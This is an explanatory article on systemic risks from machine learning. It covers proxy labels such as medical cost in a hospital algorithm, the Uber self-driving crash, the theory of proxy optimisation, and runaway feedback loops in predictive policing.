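# Systemic risks from machine learning: proxies, feedback loops, competition and failing institutions

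## What makes a risk from machine learning systemic

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software learns its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Hospitals, police forces, banks, employers and social media companies use it to score, rank and select. Systemic risk from machine learning is the possibility that ordinary systems, working roughly as their builders intended and used by people with no bad intent, could do harm that spreads through a whole public service, market or society. Much of the discussion of machine learning's dangers is instead about systems that break or people who abuse them.

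### How a model learns, and what happens afterwards

A spam filter goes through the full cycle. Its developers collect thousands of emails that people have already marked as spam or not spam; those marks are the labels. They choose a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters, and run a procedure that changes the parameters little by little to shrink the gap between the function's outputs and the labels. Training, in other words, looks for the parameters θ that make the average error over n examples as small as possible:

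$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an email, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the model's guess and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong guess. If the labels contain mistakes, or measure something slightly different from what the developers care about, the procedure still fits the model to them.

The developers then test the model on labelled emails they kept out of training. In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) point out that a good score on such a test is a guide to performance in use only if the setting where the model is used resembles the data it was built from, and often it doesn't.

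Once a spam filter is deployed, its guesses become decisions. It scores each message, and those that score above a threshold someone has set go to the junk folder. A system that handles benefit claims or job applications in the same way is an automated decision system, which is software that makes or shapes decisions about people or transactions, using either a learned model or fixed rules. Spammers change their habits, so developers eventually retrain the filter on newer emails. The old filter has already sorted those emails, and users rarely check the junk folder to correct its mistakes.

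A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they care about. For example, a school wants its pupils to understand mathematics but cannot observe understanding directly, so it looks at exam marks. The marks are a decent guide until teachers start drilling for the exam. Machine learning almost always needs a proxy, because the $y$ in the formula has to be something that somebody recorded, and what the people in charge want (their true objective) is seldom recorded.

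In a feedback loop, a system's output changes the world and so changes the system's later input. Suppose a restaurant app lists the most-reviewed places first. More diners go there and write reviews, which keeps those places at the top. A better restaurant that opens later may never collect enough reviews to compete. The app's data therefore partly reflect its own earlier rankings as well as public taste.

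An externality is a harm that an actor's choice imposes on others and that the actor does not bear. When a navigation app sends drivers down a residential street to avoid a jam, each driver saves three minutes and the residents get the traffic. Suppose a choice is worth b dollars to an actor, costs the actor c dollars, and does e dollars of harm to everyone else. The actor goes ahead whenever b is greater than c, but society as a whole loses whenever b is less than c + e. Choices with b between c and c + e are therefore good for the actor but bad on balance, and an actor can make them without being careless or malicious.

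### Accident, misuse and structure

Policy debate about AI was slow to consider systemic harms. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts usually divided the risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse covers people who use AI unethically, for instance to fake a politician's voice or automate phishing. Accidents occur when systems behave in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both categories direct attention to the last step in the causal chain, where a person misuses a system or a system fails. They therefore favor remedies aimed at that step, such as ethics guidelines, restrictions on dangerous technology, punishment and better engineering.

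In their view, the two categories leave out how a technology changes the environment and the incentives around it. Their example is from the First World War. Europe's railways worked as designed and no one misused them, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped to turn a set of largely defensive decisions into a general war.

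Their structural perspective consists of two questions. The first is how AI changes the environment in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI allowed one state to track another's submarines and missiles, the other state would have reason to escalate early in a crisis, before it lost them, and the resulting war could be fought without autonomous weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered this as an illustration whose plausibility was still an open question. The second question is how the environment changes AI. Here they cited the American defence official Bob Work, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. Work knew about the risk of accidents, but caution can look like a disadvantage when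 a rival may not share it.

To tell the perspectives apart, they asked what would happen to the risk if one agent behaved better. Removing a malicious user or making an engineer more careful should considerably reduce the risk from misuse or accident. In many situations, though, the risk is structural, meaning that it would stay about the same because somebody else in the same position would face the same pressures. They compared it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

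### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. On this account, better engineers might have helped, but the career pressure inside the company and the market pressure outside it would have remained.

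The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings nine months after that essay, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report complicates the story. The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded the record of her movement at each switch, so it could not predict her path. It did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

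Volvo had built an automatic emergency brake into the car, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank conflicting commands. Uber's software waited one second before braking after it detected an emergency, because the company worried about false alarms. If the hardest braking it allowed could not prevent a collision by then, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. Volvo later simulated the crash with its factory system switched on and perfect sensors. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

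The board found that the probable cause was the human operator, whose phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. It listed Uber's weak safety culture and Arizona's limited oversight of testing among the contributing factors. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no safety plan. Its supervisors rarely watched footage from the cameras facing the operators, and about five months before the crash, the unit had cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

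The technical explanation for the disabled Volvo brake weakens Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural reading of the crash, though not completely. When Uber resumed testing that December, it had moved its radar to another frequency and left Volvo's system on, which suggests that the conflict had been solvable all along but had not been anyone's priority. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own test also seems at first to count against them, because a change in one person's behaviour would most likely have prevented this death. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

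But the test concerns the level of risk, which a single event measures poorly. People are very bad at watching a machine that seldom fails, and the board noted that they get worse at it as the machine gets better. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe, so replacing the distracted one with a conscientious one would still have left hundreds of others alone in their cars, doing the same dull task with nobody checking on them. The staffing and supervision are therefore stronger evidence of a structural risk than the brake is.

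### What "systemic" adds

While "structural" describes where a risk comes from, "systemic" describes how far its harm can spread. The word has a longer history in finance, which Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh trace in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) from the bank runs of the 1930s to the crisis of 2008. Economists often cite Kaufman and Scott's definition, which reserves the term for the breakdown of an entire system rather than its individual parts. After 2008, the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz emphasized the chain of losses that one event sets off from institution to institution. For example, a bank that fails cannot pay what it owes to other banks. Some of those then fail too, and depositors elsewhere withdraw their money because they can't tell which bank will fail next.

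Hacker and colleagues draw four dimensions of systemic risk from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and complex systems science. The first is scale, or how much of the system the harm reaches. The second is collective harm, which exceeds the total of individual losses because an institution or a social function stops working. The third is irreversibility, and the fourth is the tendency of failures to spread through connections in ways that no one can fully predict.

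The Uber crash was barely systemic on those dimensions. The death was irreversible, but the harm was confined to one road, and within days the governor of Arizona ordered the company to stop its tests in the state. So a risk can have structural causes without being systemic. Conversely, if hundreds of hospitals used one model that contained a simple coding error, the harm could be systemic even with no competitive pressure behind it. Tan and colleagues therefore count the scale of deployment as a separate risk factor, along with whether the people affected can opt out.

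The EU's 2024 AI Act uses "systemic" more narrowly. Under *Article 3*, a risk is systemic only if it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which include the large language models behind chatbots. The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market", because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. It must also be able to be "propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model into the products that other firms build on it. The examples in *Recital 110*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, include major accidents and the disruption of critical sectors.

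This definition includes both scale and spread. The problem is the term "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A simple scoring model in a benefits office therefore poses no systemic risk in the Act's sense, however many families it harms (the Act deals with some such systems separately, as "high-risk"). Hacker and colleagues call the link to the most advanced models a conceptual error. They point out that older image generators have produced sexualised fakes of real people on a large scale. A model can also drop out of the category merely because a stronger one appears, while its users and effects stay the same. They accept that a legislator may want to put extra duties only on the developers of the largest models, but that decision about whom to regulate need not define the risk. The older financial sense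 is more useful for hospital scores, benefit checks and trading models.

### Whether "structural" means anything

A sceptic can object that almost every accident has structural causes if one looks back far enough, so calling a risk "systemic" does not distinguish it from other risks. An accident caused by a distracted operator, for example, could be traced to pressure from the operator's employer, then to the employer's rivals, and then to the rivals' investors.

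The forum essay *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, argues that structure is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk, rather than a separate category of risk. The Uber crash can therefore be an accident and also have structural causes. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much changing the incentives would reduce a given risk. If many hikers might set off an avalanche, rerouting the steep trail could save more lives than instructing each hiker. Uber made the equivalent changes after the crash by putting a second operator back in the car and monitoring attention in real time. The essay also recognizes cases that fit neither of the older labels, such as the damage that fossil fuels do to the climate while working exactly as intended.

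Researchers disagree about which terms obscure blame. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), complained that "accident" makes an obvious and neglected danger sound unforeseeable. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that it is "structural" that makes a problem sound like nobody's fault, whereas the public talks about the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still blames Boeing. Krueger agreed that this was a good point about rhetoric but still thought "structural" was often the better description, because talk of accidents leads people to think that developers need only be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them towards less care.

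In the comments on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, one of its authors later doubted that the term was worth the trouble, and wrote that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often in combination. That seems right, but it weakens the idea less than it may appear to. People can still be responsible for a structural harm, as Uber's managers were when they chose to send operators out alone. Calling the harm structural adds the claim that someone else in the same position would probably have done much the same, which evidence can support or refute.

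Four mechanisms recur in documented cases, from American hospitals to AI laboratories. A system optimizes a proxy that drifts away from the true objective. Its own decisions distort the data it learns from. Organizations that slow down to fix these problems lose ground to competitors. Correction fails because the people who could notice the damage and stop it lack the information, authority or motive to do so.

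## Medical cost as a stand-in for medical need in American hospitals

Care-management programmes give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. They are expensive, so American health systems use software to help choose who gets a place. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the largest. Its scores predicted patients' medical costs, and Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

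### Why developers chose cost

A health system wants to give places in the programme to the patients who would benefit most. It can't measure benefit directly, because it would have to know how each patient's year would go both with the programme and without it, and only one of those happens. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. But no database records need either, so the developers of this algorithm used cost as a proxy for need and trained the algorithm to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year.

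Using cost as a stand-in for need looked reasonable because sicker people generally receive more care, and insurance claims record its cost accurately. The programmes also exist partly to save money, so it seemed sensible to give early help to the patients with the largest future bills. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies developed similar tools.

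The software uses a year of insurance claims, including a patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. The health system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically qualified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme. For everyone above the 55th percentile, it sent the patient's primary care doctor information and asked the doctor to consider enrolment.

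### Equal scores, unequal illness

The team studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. It had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it was trained on and the patients' later medical records. Outside researchers usually lack this access and have to guess how a commercial algorithm works.

Their test was whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups. If R is the score and Y is some later outcome, the score is unbiased with respect to Y when

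$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{White}]$$

Black and White patients with the same score should have the same outcome on average. The algorithm came close to meeting this standard for cost, the outcome it was built to predict, so a check against cost would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

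The algorithm failed the test when Y was health. At the 97th percentile, where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, less well-controlled diabetes, and more severe kidney failure and anaemia. From earlier trials and long-term studies, the team calculated that the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

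This happened because the hospital's Black patients received less care for the same degree of illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average, and $1,144 less when the team matched the specific conditions. Their average bill was higher overall, at $8,442 against $7,540, but they also had more active conditions, averaging 1.9 against 1.2. Their care involved less spending on surgery and specialists and more on emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if treatment often came late.

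Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain this. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested that poorer patients have more trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, and that race also affects how doctors and patients deal with each other. They cited an experiment in which Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when they were randomly assigned to a Black doctor rather than a White one.

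Predicting cost more accurately would not have solved the problem, because the costs themselves reflected the unequal access. Greater accuracy also does not guarantee equal treatment. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that used claims from about 4.2 million people in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The model explained 44% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, compared with 15% for the government's current formula. But it put 15.8% of Black and 22.9% of Hispanic patients in the tenth of the population with the lowest predicted costs, compared with 10.1% and 12.2% under the current formula.

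That model is meant for setting payments to insurers, so cost is the right thing for it to predict. But when it predicts a low cost for a patient, the insurer receives less for covering that patient. Shenfeld and colleagues warn that a badly designed payment system could reinforce undertreatment of minority patients, and they leave open how their own model affects equity.

### What happened when researchers changed the label

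Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how many places the bias had shifted by simulating a correction. They replaced a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The second figure, which appears in the paper's abstract, is easy to misread because no algorithm produced it. The swaps relied on how ill patients turned out to be, which a real algorithm would have to predict, and they never moved a sick White patient from below the cut-off to above it.

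Another experiment is a better guide to what developers could achieve. The team trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the label. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The team tested each model on patients it had kept out of training. For the patients each model ranked in its top 3%, the table shows their share of all later cost and illness, and the percentage who were Black.

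| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could have defended any of the three models by the usual standards, yet the Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubled between the top row and the bottom one. Patients selected on health accounted for 12.1% of total costs, compared with 16.5% for those selected on cost. A health system that cares only about its budget might therefore still prefer the cost label, but one that is sincere about prioritizing need should not.

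Doctors did little to correct the scores, although they had the final say for most patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black (18.2% in a summary table in the same paper). If the health system had picked patients at random within each score level, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference the paper reports as statistically insignificant. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each level would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

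The team then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two groups kept the existing model but replaced its label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. In a test on past records, this reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The paper describes a plan to put improved labels into the product, but reports no results from patients selected by a corrected version.

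### Choosing a label before the harm is done

Most later work accepts this diagnosis and examines how a developer could catch such an error earlier. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a paper on research ethics, argues that standard checks would not have helped, because a conventional validity test would have approved cost as a reliable measure of how much care people use. Such a test does not assess whether use is an acceptable stand-in for need when some groups find it harder to get care.

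One practical answer is to compare labels before building the full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* introduces a measure for this called AEquity. Its developers tested it on 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. They labelled the records in turn with total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, and report that this small sample was enough to identify the label that least distorted the comparison between the two groups.

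The care-management model at UC Davis Health predicts whether a patient will go to an emergency department or be in hospital within a year, rather than predicting medical cost. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* compares those predictions with what happened to patients of different races, genders and neighbourhoods. Comparing groups is better than checking only the average, but hospital visits still measure care received, so they miss people who are ill and stay at home.

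Counting chronic conditions has a similar weakness, because a condition enters the record only after somebody diagnoses it. Black patients in the 2019 study made 4.3 outpatient visits a year, compared with 4.9 for White patients, although they were sicker. A count of diagnoses may therefore understate how ill the Black patients were. The laboratory results make it hard to dismiss the basic finding on these grounds. The replacement label is still a proxy for need, though a better one than cost.

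An average can also hide errors that cancel out. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, re-examined the care-management algorithm using the artificial patient records that the 2019 team had published in place of the confidential originals. They converted its scores into predictions of chronic illness and sorted the records into groups of similar patients. They detected no error overall, but the predictions were too low for the sickest third of the records and too high for the rest.

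In that sickest third, the scores were too low for both races and Black patients were over-represented, but a gap between Black and White patients also remained within the group. A developer could reduce the first problem by predicting severe illness better for everybody. The second is a separate problem because it concerns patients who look alike in the data and still fare differently. Since the records were synthetic, the audit is better evidence that the two problems can coexist than of how large each one was in the hospital.

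Cost still plays a part in selecting patients. *Identifying persistent high-cost patients in the hospital for care management* (de Ruijter, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) describes models developed in the Netherlands to find patients whose costs would stay high for years. The models were intended for use alongside a clinician's assessment of need, so cost alone would not decide who was selected.

### What happens when someone maximises a proxy

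Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target, as exam marks do when teachers start drilling for the exam. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about the difficulties of managing Britain's money supply.

The hospital algorithm only partly fits Goodhart's law, which describes how a proxy that may have begun as a good measure gets worse as people optimise for it. Nobody ran up medical bills to get a place in the programme. The case shows that a proxy can be wrong from the start, since cost was already a poor measure of Black patients' needs before any software used it.

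*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models that process mathematically. A state of the world is a list of n features, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, and people's true utility $u(s)$ increases with every feature. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if $c(s) \le 0$, where $c$ also increases with every feature. Each feature $s_i$ has a minimum $b_i$ below which it can't fall. An optimiser changes the state step by step to increase a proxy that depends on only $k < n$ of the features.

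They prove that if this process settles at a final state $s^*$, then

$$s^*_j = b_j \quad \text{for every feature } j \text{ that the proxy leaves out}$$

Suppose the optimiser has finished and some feature outside the proxy is still above its minimum. Lowering that feature slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy. The optimiser could use those resources on a feature inside the proxy and get a higher value, so it had not finished. It runs down the features outside the proxy because they use resources without raising the proxy's value, and no hostility towards them is required.

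The model describes proxies that cover part of what people value, as when a social media company measures advertising revenue but not its users' well-being. Medical cost is instead a separate quantity that tends to rise and fall with need. The philosopher Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the proof also works for such correlated proxies, because it does not use the true utility. A correlation that held in past data therefore offers no protection once someone optimises the proxy hard enough.

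Even so, the theorem applies only loosely to hospitals, because the algorithm ranked existing patients for a fixed number of places and could not drive anyone's health to a minimum. A similar trade-off does appear in the table above, where selecting for higher cost meant selecting for less illness, but it was mild because patients who cost more are usually ill.

### A worked example

Running a feature down to its minimum is not always bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say themselves that it may not even be suboptimal, for instance if the neglected feature mattered little. Neth uses an example with two features to work out when it does harm. Let x be happiness and y beauty, both at least zero. True utility is x + y, and resources limit the possible states to those where

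$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

Each extra unit of either feature uses twice as much as the unit before it, so a balanced state uses the least for a given utility. Utility is highest, at 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. Suppose beauty is hard to measure, and an optimiser maximises x alone.

The optimiser starts at x = 3 and y = 3, where utility is 6. This uses 16 of the 20 units of resources, so it can at first raise x without reducing y. After that, it has to reduce y to raise x further. The table shows the most favourable route, on which the optimiser reduces y only when it must.

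| Stage | x (the proxy) | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources run out | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Back to the starting level | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Further trade-offs | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy keeps improving throughout, but it is a good guide only at first. When the spare resources run out, the optimiser starts losing y at a rate of 1.5 units per unit of x gained. The rate rises to 9 by the fourth row and 19 at the end. Most of the damage comes from gaining the last quarter of a unit of x.

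If the optimiser instead starts at x = 2 and y = 2, where utility is only 4, it ends in the same corner, with utility slightly higher at about 4.25. Stopping at x = 4 and y = 2 would have given 6. The proxy and the final state are the same in both cases, so whether the result counts as a harm depends on the starting utility.

It also depends on how far the neglected feature can fall. If y could drop to −10, the optimiser would push it that low to gain a little more x, and utility would end at about −5.7 from either starting point.

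### When the harm is certain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wanted a condition under which maximising a proxy is bound to end badly. Their condition is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a compact set. Roughly, a set is compact if it includes its own edges and doesn't extend forever in any direction. This means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. They prove that under this condition, and only under it, maximising any incomplete proxy can push utility below any given level, provided the minimum of a neglected feature is low enough.

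Neth objects that compactness is too weak to guarantee actual harm. The two-feature example satisfies it, but the optimiser that starts at (2, 2) still ends with a better outcome than it started with. This is consistent with the theorem because of its proviso about low minimums, since beauty can't fall below zero in the example. A hospital or a government therefore can't tell from compactness alone whether a proxy will leave it worse off.

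He also thinks the condition is too strong, because it excludes cases where proxies plainly do harm. Replace the utility x + y with

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x+y)}}$$

This function increases whenever x + y increases, so it ranks all the states in the same order as before, and the optimiser that starts at (3, 3) still ends in a worse state. But the new utility is never negative, so the set of feasible states with a utility of at least zero now includes every feasible state, however low its features go. That set is unbounded, so it is not compact.

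Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell set out to show that losses can be unlimited. Their condition suits that claim, because losses cannot be unlimited where utility has a floor. It is less useful for the ordinary worry that a proxy will make things worse than they are now, so Neth proposes two other conditions for that case.

One condition, which he calls Minimal Balance, holds if every state with the highest possible true utility has at least one feature outside the proxy above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome, because it drives all those outside features to their minimums. The example meets this condition from both starting points, since the best state requires a good deal of beauty.

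Maximising the proxy can miss the best outcome and still improve on the present, so Neth adds a stricter condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some feature outside the proxy is above its minimum today and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. The condition holds starting from (3, 3), because no state without beauty has a utility above 4.25, but it fails starting from (2, 2).

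Both conditions concern where the process ends, not how long it takes to get there, and Neth acknowledges that a proxy can do good in the short run. His model also gives the optimiser complete control over every feature, which no hospital or company has. In practice, the theory may be most useful as a reason to check whether a proxy omits things that people value and that are currently in reasonable shape, since those things can get worse.

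### Changing the proxy or stopping in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to forbid the optimiser to change anything outside the proxy, which works in the model but requires the optimiser to protect things nobody has listed. The other is to replace the proxy at regular intervals with the features that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. In the example, beauty adds four times as much as happiness by this measure at x = 4 and y = 2, so by then people should have told the optimiser to pursue beauty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates keep raising utility for some time if the optimiser wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can react.

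Neth replies that people who could work out which feature matters most at every step would hardly need a proxy. He prefers the more modest rule of optimising a proxy only while things seem to be getting better, then looking for a better proxy. He also offers a way to decide whether better measurement is worthwhile. In the example, maximising x yields 4.25 and the best possible result is 6.64, so it would be worth sacrificing up to about 2.4 units of utility to find and pursue the true objective.

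American hospitals could have replaced cost with a better measure of medical need fairly easily. Medical records already contained diagnoses and test results, and Obermeyer and colleagues could keep the manufacturer's data and training procedure and change only the label. They stressed that producing a good label still takes medical knowledge and repeated experiment. Even so, the effort needed to measure health somewhat better was small compared with the harm done by leaving it out.

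Neth's rule for stopping would have been harder to follow, because it relies on somebody noticing that things are going wrong. The predictions of cost were accurate for both races, so the developers saw no warning in the figure they watched. A doctor who saw one patient at a time could not easily tell that White patients were usually healthier than Black patients with the same score. Researchers found the pattern only when they compared the scores of nearly 50,000 patients with their medical records.

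## Predictive policing and the data a system creates for itself

The hospital software was built on a poor measure of need. Software that directs police patrols can also make its own data worse, because officers record many offences only in the places they visit. Simulations and proofs show how the software could keep sending patrols to the same streets, regardless of where crime happens. There is much less evidence that this has happened in a working police force.

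### From crime records to patrol maps

Place-based predictive policing tries to forecast where crime will occur, rather than who will commit it. The best-known American product came from PredPol, a company that changed its name to Geolitica in 2021. It used only the type, place and time of past incidents. The method comes from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. The software divides a city into small squares and estimates the rate of crime in square n at time t as

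$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i < t} a\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

Here $\mu_n$ is the square's background rate and each $t_i$ is the time of an earlier incident there. The constant a sets how much an incident raises the estimate, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. If a is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary raises its square's estimate by about 0.018 crimes a day after one day, and by about 0.001 after a month. The squares with the highest estimates go on a map for officers to patrol.

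The incidents in this formula are entries in a police database. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, from discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol. Most burglaries enter the database because a victim calls. Few people call about private drug use, so drug records depend heavily on where officers look. Reports are incomplete too. *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023), from the American news outlet The Markup, cited a federal finding that only 41% of victims of violent crime had told the police.

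### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested what PredPol's published algorithm would do with police drug records from Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a statistical stand-in for the city's residents with the same demographic mix.

Drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where residents were mostly poor and non-white. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of White residents, even though the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

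So far, the algorithm had only carried forward an old bias. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime in each square the algorithm flagged, and added those extra crimes to the data for later days. The gap between the predicted rate in targeted squares and the rate elsewhere kept growing. They thought the 20% figure was plausible for officers under pressure to make arrests, but they did not measure it. Their simulation therefore shows that the algorithm would amplify such an effect, but not how large the effect is on real streets.

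Critics pointed out that PredPol did not forecast drug crime, that people may use drugs away from home, and that the company used crime reports rather than arrests. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because health surveys offered an independent check. About 65% of the incidents involved possession, and research suggests most drug use happens indoors. Their data also included reports that led to no arrest, and reporting itself varies between neighbourhoods.

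That last reply is convincing about bias but less so about feedback. Uneven reporting can distort a map of crime, but it creates a feedback loop only if patrols change how many reports come in.

### Two districts and an urn

Ensign and colleagues stripped the problem down to an urn of coloured balls. Imagine a police force with one officer and two districts, A and B. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in A and each black ball for one in B. Every day goes as follows:

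1. The officer draws a ball at random, goes to the matching district and puts the ball back. A district's chance of a visit therefore equals its share of the records.
2. The officer discovers a crime with probability $\lambda_A$ in A or $\lambda_B$ in B, which are the true crime rates.
3. If the officer discovers one, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

The model makes an assumption that favors the police, which is that officers find crime at exactly its true rate wherever they go. The aim is to give each district a share of patrols equal to its share of crime.

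Suppose the officer finds a crime on 20% of visits to A and 30% of visits to B. District B then has 60% of the crime and should get 60% of the patrols. Each district starts with ten records. To remove the effect of chance, the table uses the average result of 100 patrols at a time.

| Round | Patrols to A | Patrols to B | Found in A | Found in B | Records for A | Records for B | B's share of records |
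|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 56% |
| 2 | 44.4 | 55.6 | 8.9 | 16.7 | 28.9 | 41.7 | 59% |
| 3 | 40.9 | 59.1 | 8.2 | 17.7 | 37.1 | 59.4 | 62% |
| 4 | 38.4 | 61.6 | 7.7 | 18.5 | 44.8 | 77.9 | 63% |
| 5 | 36.5 | 63.5 | 7.3 | 19.0 | 52.1 | 96.9 | 65% |
| 10 | 30.7 | 69.3 | 6.1 | 20.8 | 84.8 | 197.8 | 70% |

District B's share passes the correct 60% in the third round and keeps rising. The record counts its higher crime rate twice, once because each visit turns up more crime and again because the earlier finds have brought more visits. If x is A's share of the balls, the chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

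$$\frac{x\lambda_A}{x\lambda_A + (1-x)\lambda_B}$$

When A has the lower crime rate, this is smaller than x for every x between 0 and 1, so the share can settle only at 0 or 1. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols, even if A's rate is 10% and B's is 11%.

The shift toward B can take a very long time. In the example above, B reaches 80% of patrols after about 45 rounds but needs about 450 to reach 90%. With rates of 10% and 11% and ten records each, B needs about 3,700 rounds, or roughly 370,000 patrols, to reach two-thirds by the same arithmetic. An urn that keeps every record changes slowly because each new discovery is a smaller fraction of the total.

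Real systems discard old data, though. In the simulations of PredPol that Ensign and colleagues ran, the software trained only on the previous 180 days. In the extreme case where it trained only on the latest round, each retraining would multiply B's odds by $\lambda_B/\lambda_A$, or 1.5 in the example, and B's share would rise from 50% to 60%, 69%, 77%, 84%, 88% and 92%. Even with rates of 10% and 11%, it would pass 90% after 24 rounds. Developers sensibly discard old data because the world changes, but here doing so makes patrols concentrate faster.

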